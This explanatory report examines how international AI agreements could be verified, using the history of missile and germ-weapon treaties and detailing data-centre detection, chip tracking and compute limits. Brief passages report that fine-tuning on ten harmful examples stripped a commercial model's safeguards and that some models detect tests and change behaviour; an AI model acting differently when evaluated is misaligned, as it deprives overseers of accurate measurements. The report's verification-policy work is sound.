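Missiles were suited to observation from a distance because nobody could build a launch site quickly or discreetly. Each silo took months to dig and line with concrete, and it needed roads, fences and power lines. If cloud hid the site one week, a satellite could photograph it later. Test flights covered thousands of kilometres, and the other side could follow them with radar and ships.

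But a picture of a rocket didn't always show what the rocket was for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces an early failure to this problem. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while the larger space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

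In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the ability to count missiles to better satellites rather than to changes in the rockets. If better satellites were enough, governments can hope for a similar breakthrough in sensors for AI. But if the rockets had to change first, a better sensor will be of little use as long as dangerous and harmless models run on identical equipment.

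### The 1972 agreement

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, the Soviet Union had increased its land-based intercontinental missiles from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks. The United States had 1,054, plus 656 missiles on submarines. Under the agreement, neither side could start new silos on land, and each could add launchers on submarines only by giving up older ones.

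Each side would rely on its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, known in diplomacy as "national technical means", instead of sending inspectors to the other country. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment, so blinding a satellite or hiding a silo under a roof became a breach in itself.

The agreement soon produced a dispute that satellites alone could not settle. In 1973 American analysts saw new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. Soviet officials said the silos would hold launch crews and their equipment, not missiles. The two governments discussed the matter in a private commission, and in 1977, with many of the silos finished, the United States accepted the explanation. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American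 think tank, still lists them among alleged Soviet violations. Even with missiles, a government could see an object clearly and remain unsure of its purpose for years.

### What the photographs left out

The agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them, but it left out much of what made the missiles dangerous. The United States was already fitting single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. From above, a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. Over the rest of the decade both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking the freeze. Spare missiles in warehouses didn't count. On land, the limit covered only fixed launchers, which left out missiles on trucks that could move at night.

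Negotiators first dealt with warheads by inventing counting rules. Under a second agreement, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, a missile counted as a multiple-warhead missile if its type had flown with several warheads, whatever its silo contained. Nobody had to look inside the silos, because the test flights were visible. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991, gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads for counting purposes.

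The United States and the Soviet Union needed on-site inspectors to count mobile missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial secrets.

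The final version was narrower. American inspectors stayed outside one Soviet missile factory, at Votkinsk, and checked what came out. The factory also made a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, so the inspectors used a sensor that could identify the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design. For the first few years, each government could ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile garages and roll the launchers outside, so that its satellites could count them.

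By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

The New START treaty of 2010 went furthest in counting warheads. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and could each carry out 18 inspections a year, as SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes. Ten of these were at operational bases, where the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried and the inspectors picked one missile to check. Technicians opened its nose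 but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing how they worked.

Checking so few missiles still made large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a country had 400 missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten random checks a year would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of the 40 in the first year, and an 88 percent chance over two years. If the country cheated on only four missiles, the chance would be about 10 percent a year. The United States could accept that risk because a few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has 1,550, whereas a single forbidden model might be the entire violation of an AI agreement.

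### The end of New START

Good verification did not save New START. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in what the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* calls the treaty's "transparency process". In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the main limits for another year, but "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not responded when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). That day Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026).

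It is unclear whether any restraint survived. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But in October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that the two countries had no treaty on their arsenals, no unspoken understanding and no talks. Washington wants China to join any new agreement. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia wants British and French weapons included too.

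Satellites can still photograph silos, but no inspector is checking how many warheads the missiles carry. New START lapsed mainly for political reasons: Russia's war in Ukraine, American distrust, and China's growing arsenal, which the treaty did not limit. AI negotiators should expect politics to threaten their agreements too, because monitoring makes an agreement possible but doesn't give either side a reason to renew it.

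### Germ weapons, the opposite case

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, shows how hard it is to police an activity that needs no distinctive facility like a missile silo. It bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. Drug companies and universities everywhere use the same small, ordinary equipment that a weapons program would need. Members can complain to the Security Council about a violation.

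The Soviet Union hid much of its secret biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that believable. American satellites had photographed the site, but the pictures couldn't prove what was inside. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. American and British experts later visited Russia, but Russia never let them into its main military laboratories.

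From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch a country determined to cheat and would expose the secrets of its own biodefence programme and drug companies. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder to hide, but the talks collapsed.

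Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to consider verification again, among other subjects, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. They had not agreed on a verification system by then, and must hold their next full review by 2027. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how it would work. AI might help analysts search scientific papers and trade records for suspicious patterns, but it would still have trouble telling a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory if both bought the same equipment.

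### Seeing enough without revealing too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms treaties are rare because monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating may also help a rival attack or overtake the inspected country. If no level of openness is high enough to catch cheating and low enough to avoid giving the rival that advantage, no agreement is possible, even if both countries would be better off with one.

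Their model shows what raises the minimum. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period. Success would be worth G more to the cheat than getting caught. The agreement saves the two sides S in total, by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the cheat stands to lose up to that amount if the deal ends. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Leaving aside any discount for the future, the agreement can hold only if

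(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 0.5 for k and 5 for S, monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of attempts if G is 30, and at least 78 percent if G is 45. A government that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive should therefore insist on very intrusive monitoring.

The most inspection a country will accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. Britain refused inspections of its armed forces between the world wars because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq in the 1990s, the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Letting inspectors in would have helped the United States to overthrow him, so he obstructed them. American officials took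 this as proof that he had something to hide. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and the misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

An innocent government may refuse to cooperate for fear of what else the inspectors would learn, which makes it harder for a treaty to count refusal as a violation. An AI treaty would need a way for such a government to offer different evidence.

Countries may accept very little inspection of their AI. An inspector who copies a model's weights leaves with the model itself, while one who visits a missile base may learn where to aim but can't take a missile. A country might also refuse inspection to hide how far behind it is. In a study that Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding found a similar obstacle when the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear safety. When the technology was complex, the help was useful only after experts had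 exchanged sensitive details.

Coe and Vaynman suggest several ways to check compliance while exposing fewer secrets. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only whether the country had complied, although the country might suspect that the third party's staff included spies. Better sensors could make visits unnecessary. Countries with a free press and privately owned facilities also have less left to hide. The sensor at Votkinsk is perhaps the most useful precedent for AI, because it gave inspectors one answer and revealed nothing else. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would apply the same idea to an AI model by revealing only an agreed result.

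### Technologies that look the same and are everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. They classified 24 technologies and compared the results with past attempts at arms control.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits are easiest to agree | Warships, aircraft and artillery: limits work with satellites or restricted inspections |
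| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material: limits need intrusive inspections, which countries can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no limits |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, but a visitor to one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept the atomic agency's inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table a "dead zone", where only close inspection can detect cheating, but such inspection exposes too much. Their main example is weapons that attack satellites. The superpowers tried to ban them three times between 1978 and 1989. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find in the dead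 zone, and it lacks verification, which fits their theory.

They expect military AI to fall there too, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". A military model may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and armed forces and companies are building AI into almost everything. A government that let inspectors read that code might reveal the workings of many of its other systems.

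That conclusion seems too strong for AI as a whole. The argument is about separating military from civilian uses, which a cap on all very large training runs wouldn't require. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian or military. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the ban would have done enormous harm to ordinary life. A cap on training would also hurt civilian users, though there are far fewer frontier AI developers than there were vehicle makers. Vaynman and Volpe's study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test whether governments could control AI chips.

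For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest rules about behaviour instead. Governments would agree not to do certain things and watch for the effects of violations. The disadvantage is that a violation is detected only after it has done damage. That may be bearable for a cyberattack on a hospital, but not for a catastrophe that cannot be undone.

Whether adversaries reach an agreement depends on politics as well as technology. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can open the way to an agreement.

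### From a missile to a model

AI capabilities lack most of the features that helped inspectors count missiles. First, a missile is a single object. Under the 1987 treaty, crews burned, crushed or blew up missiles while inspectors watched. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can watch a company delete the file but cannot know whether someone has kept a copy.

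A missile also has a length, a diameter and a range that the other side can estimate, while an AI capability has no outward signs to measure. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the building looks the same whether its chips are being used to design a virus or to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. A country that wanted a reliable long-range missile had to test it in flight, where others could watch, whereas developers can test AI models indoors.

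What a model can do depends partly on how people use it. The same weights may fail at a task when given a plain question, but succeed with better instructions, more time to work or a set of software tools. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such changes improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A model could therefore pass an inspection in March and exceed the agreed limit in June because someone had written better software around it. The AI institutes varied the settings in their joint hacking tests for this reason.

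Further training can change the model itself. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from a commercial OpenAI model by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have improved safeguards since then, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further without asking the developer. By contrast, a country with a short-range missile had to build a different missile to reach intercontinental range.

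Finally, tests may understate what a model can do, because some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Rost noted in 2026.

Even with an honest model, a test is better at proving that an ability exists than that it doesn't. If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below 3 percent. But if the rate were 1 percent, someone who tried 1,000 times would still succeed about ten times. The estimate also applies only to the instructions and tools the testers used, and a government accused of breaking a limit could dispute each of those choices.

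AI models are easier to check than missiles in one respect, because a short calculation on a model's file produces a digital fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. If inspectors record the fingerprint when they test a model, they can later check whether a company still holds exactly the same file. They would need further proof that the company's computers were running that file, and they would have to repeat the work often because developers frequently update their models.

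### Which AI rules can anyone check?

The table sorts possible rules by the evidence that outsiders could obtain at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law that requires safety tests | The published law and how officials apply it | Yes, from outside |
| Keep a public product from giving dangerous help | Tests by ordinary users | Partly, from outside |
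| Test each model before release | The model, the test records and a fingerprint of the file | Only with access |
| Stay below a limit on training compute | Chips, data centres and records of their use | Only with access |
| Build no model with a certain dangerous ability | Tests of every model, including secret ones | Not yet |
| Destroy every copy of a banned model | Every device that might hold the file | Not yet |
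| Keep a lawful model out of forbidden military uses | Military software and orders | Not yet |

Outside checks are useful but limited. Anyone can question a public chatbot and publish a dangerous answer, which proves that its safeguards failed in that case. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and that model may be the company's most capable.

With access, inspectors could check whether a developer did what it promised, which is much easier than judging whether its model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that, for most rules on models, data and code, inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code the developer really used. They can then run whatever tests the agreement requires. Employees could help with this immediately. Pasechnik exposed a programme that satellites couldn't, and a treaty that protected whistleblowers would need no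 new technology, though it would depend on someone being willing to talk.

No foreseeable inspection could show that a country has no dangerous model anywhere. But negotiators could turn part of that goal into duties inspectors can check, such as testing every large model, guarding its weights and reporting the compute used to train it. A limit on training compute would follow the 1972 missile agreement most closely, because it restricts physical equipment rather than capability. It would probably also develop the same weakness. Just as the superpowers put more warheads on each permitted missile, developers keep getting more capability out of each computing operation, so governments would have to revise the limit far more often than every five years.

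## Checking the chips and data centres behind AI

To enforce a limit on training compute, an agency would have to find the computers, count their chips and check what the chips were doing. Satellites can already find most large data centres that nobody has tried to hide, and inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Small hidden sites are much harder to find, and they become more of a threat each year as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

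### Why computing stands in for capability

Ansari gives three reasons why governments can regulate computing more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Training a large model takes buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Governments can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips, as the United States has tried to do with China. And anyone with access to the records can add up the computing operations, but there is no similar way to measure how dangerous a model is.

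Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists 96 AI data centres whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest by power capacity is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1.037 gigawatts.

Few companies make or own the equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging of chips and memory together. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The US government could therefore learn about most of the world's AI computing from five companies that are subject to US law.

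Some laws already impose duties on AI developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risks, and its developer has to assess those risks and report serious incidents. The United States had a compute-based reporting rule from 2023 until January 2025. But Ansari notes that regulators have relied on the developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them. A government may accept self-reported figures from companies it can fine, but it is unlikely to accept them from a rival state.

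Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can improve a model after its main training or train a small model on a larger one's answers. A compute limit is therefore more useful for picking out models that need close attention than for showing which ones are safe.

### Declared sites, new chips and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. An agency would have to keep declared sites within the rules, make sure new chips go only to those sites, and find any existing undeclared capacity. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by these tasks and found that the proposals concentrate on declared sites.

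They argue that the search for hidden sites will be the first check to fail as limits become stricter. If inspectors can't tell what a declared site is doing, they can have its power cut. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make them. Neither option helps with a site that nobody has found.

This weakness affects the whole agreement, because a government that plans to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a system of checks by its weakest part. If inspectors caught 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a careful cheat would build a hidden site and face a 20 percent chance of being caught. Raising the detection rate at declared sites to 99 percent would make almost no difference.

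### Finding a data centre from above

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether the suspected country has to cooperate. Satellites are useful because they don't require the country's permission.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top. The second is rows of backup generators along the walls. The third is a nearby electrical substation, though in China it is often inside its own building.

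Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. But Epoch's analysts once mistook the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

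The best evidence on how small a data centre satellites can find comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to identify which buildings are data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

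A high success rate on known data centres also doesn't show how often a program mistakes other buildings for them. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a search of a million, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check, about the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

Smaller sites are hard to find because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's 2023 estimates of the worldwide numbers. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

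| Size of site | Power | What is visible outside | Data centres of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two figures |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

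A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look unusual in the United States, where only 3 percent of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But a 100-chip site needs only the kind of air conditioning that 43 percent of all American commercial buildings have.

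If inspectors made about 3,000 visits a year, as the atomic agency does, they could visit each of 1,325 data centres about twice a year, but each of 30,000 only once every ten years. Pilz and Heim's counts cover all kinds of data centre and probably miss many in China.

Electricity records can narrow the search for AI data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in their country alone. A foreign agency would also need the local electricity company's help, and the company's records would not show a site that generates all its own power.

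Other sensors are less useful for searching a whole country. During training, chips mostly exchange data inside the building, so intercepted internet traffic may reveal little. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

### How much the catalogues miss

Epoch has catalogued a large part of the world's AI computing from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the catalogue covered 15 percent of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch more recently estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, although the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts chips while the second measures capacity, and new chips have more capacity than old ones.

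Neither figure measures how well an agency would do against a government that hid its sites. Epoch concentrates on large data centres and finds many of them through news reports, planning documents and company announcements, which a secret project would avoid. Most are in the United States, where local authorities often publish building and air-quality permits. But Epoch is a small private group that relies mostly on public records and images anyone can buy. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and informants, so they may find much more.

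Even a large data centre can lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly and give off more heat. A government that cared more about secrecy than cost might still use it.

Researchers know little about deliberate concealment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that data centres are less likely to be hidden undersea than underground or in disguised sites on land. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They also stress that the 10-megawatt figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, which shows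 that outsiders can find sites of that size. Better methods may well find smaller ones.

### Which limits satellites could help police

The more chips a site has, the sooner it can reach the computing limits in proposed treaties. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum), 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. At that rate, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time, and 100,000 chips reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

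The table applies this to the training runs that four proposals would ban. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits.

| Banned above | Proposal | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days | Chips needed to reach it in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti's *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

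Satellites could do a lot to police a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because even a cheat who spread the computation over most of a year would need 100,000 chips and about 100 megawatts. At 10^25 FLOP, satellites would help only against a cheat in a hurry, because 1,000 chips could reach that limit in 290 days at a site that looks like a small hospital from above. At 10^24 FLOP, a patient cheat could fit the necessary chips in a shipping container.

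A hidden site of any size can do more computation by running for longer. A site just under 10 megawatts could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. It would take eight years to reach 10^27, by which time the model would probably be obsolete, but eight such sites working together could reach it in one year.

Two of the proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can compute. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. These limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running at their theoretical maximum speed, and satellites have a fair chance of finding clusters that large. But the plans would require licences for clusters of about 100 and 1,000 chips upwards, respectively, and checking who needs a licence would take other methods.

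Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be the hardest to police by satellite because its registration limit is only 16 H100 chips. No satellite could find such a small cluster, so the treaty would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips could complete a banned training run in two years, but this assumes that the chips run at their theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about five years.

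### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres. An agency would know about each new chip before anyone could hide it, and it would have to watch only a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this could work:

1. Monitors record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging.
2. The chip goes to a declared data centre, where inspectors confirm that it has arrived.
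3. Governments normally refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment to buyers outside the agreement.
4. If monitors can't follow a factory's output, the factory stops making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. The two report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A government that secretly held 1 percent of that million, or 10,000 chips, could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month.

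Even the figures for traced chips are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among companies using their financial reports, analysts' estimates and news reports. It doesn't track individual chips or show which building they are in, and its figure for China excludes smuggled chips. An agency would need serial numbers and a physical count.

If tracking worked from then on, the hidden stock of chips could not grow and would gradually wear out. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A large hidden site would need spare parts and technicians on call, any of whom could report it.

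Chips could also help to confirm their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers in known places send signals to a chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to reply from another machine, so chips would need better protection against tampering.

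Smuggling has made chip location a political issue. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips. That December Nvidia described optional software that lets customers see where their chips are. The software is useful to owners worried about theft, but because it is optional, smugglers can leave it off.

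### What to watch inside a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. They designed the layers for operations with thousands of chips running for months.

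| Layer | What it records | What the checker has to trust | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The software and work a chip has run | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Chips that can withstand a government's attempts to tamper |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A device that both sides have examined | The taps, and a way to match traffic to declared work |
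| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of how hard the chips are working | The sensors, and a neutral data centre for repeating work | The neutral data centre, and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees report | Employees' willingness to talk | Protected channels; no new technology |
| Interviews | Employees' answers and any contradictions | The interviewers' judgment | Agreed access to staff; no new technology |
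| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and informants' reports | The checker's own agencies | A way to convince other countries without revealing sources |

Chips could log their own work for inspectors. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could keep the log and sign it with a secret key, so inspectors would know which chip it came from. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip has a computing allowance and stops once that is used up, unless the authorities renew its licence.

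The hardware for these checks partly exists. H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and a chip's owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A government that started in 2027 might therefore have them in use between 2032 and 2035.

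Trusting the chip's supplier is a harder problem for rival countries. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an American chip had no secret functions, as would American inspectors checking a chip from Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and comparing them with scans of finished chips, but no one yet has a reliable way to do this.

Chips can also keep a test confidential. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspector encrypted test questions, and the chip unlocks them only for a program that both sides have approved. The program then gives a digitally signed result, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But both partners were willing to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined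 attacker could break the current technology.

**Devices outside the chips.** A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so software can check whether the traffic matches the work the company declared. Using a tap doesn't require trusting the chip's manufacturer, and technicians could add some versions to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years.

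Power meters and other sensors reveal less, but they let inspectors check a company's account of its computing. The company declares each job and how much computing it took. Inspectors use a data centre that both sides trust to rerun a sample of the jobs, and check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done.

Small errors matter a lot if the limit is low. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips can account for 95 percent of its computing time in a month. The missing 5 percent equals the output of 5,000 chips running all month, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be five times Scher and colleagues' limit, but only half a percent of a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

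Programs can also classify a chip's work from its power use and network activity. Ansari cites one that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers tested it on users who had no reason to disguise their work. Nobody has properly tested such programs on a company trying to hide what its chips are doing.

Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation. If each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent when 200 people know and 18 percent when 20 know. These figures are probably optimistic for a secret state project, because real employees don't act independently and a government would choose loyal ones and threaten the rest. Smaller sites are harder to discover through people as well as by satellite,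 since fewer people know about them.

### Using inspectors where the technology is missing

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use, for example, but secure counters inside chips are not. If governments wanted an agreement next year, they would have to do without most of the technical checks.

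Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for this. Chip counts and cameras would not show what the chips were being used for, but governments could limit the chips' capabilities.

One option is to limit the connections between chips. Technicians could group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment.

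A simpler option, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes, is to switch off any chips whose work the company can't explain. Inspectors would need only a power meter to confirm the chips were off. Idle chips still cost their owner money, so a company would have a strong reason to support better monitoring technology.

Inspections can replace some of the missing verification technology, but they are politically harder to accept. Governments that want to keep inspectors out should fund the alternatives now. Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot projects and contests in which experts try to defeat the devices, so that negotiators have tested equipment to choose from.

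### How fast a limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a secret project could get the same result about two years and one month later from a site a tenth of the size.

Suppose governments judge that models trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2027 are too dangerous to allow, and that satellites can find any site above 10 megawatts. The table shows how long it would be before a site small enough to stay hidden could train an equally capable model within one year.

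| Hidden site | Computing in one year | Years until that is enough, if the need falls 3× a year | If it falls 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips (10 MW) | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 chips (1 MW) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.0 | 10.8 |
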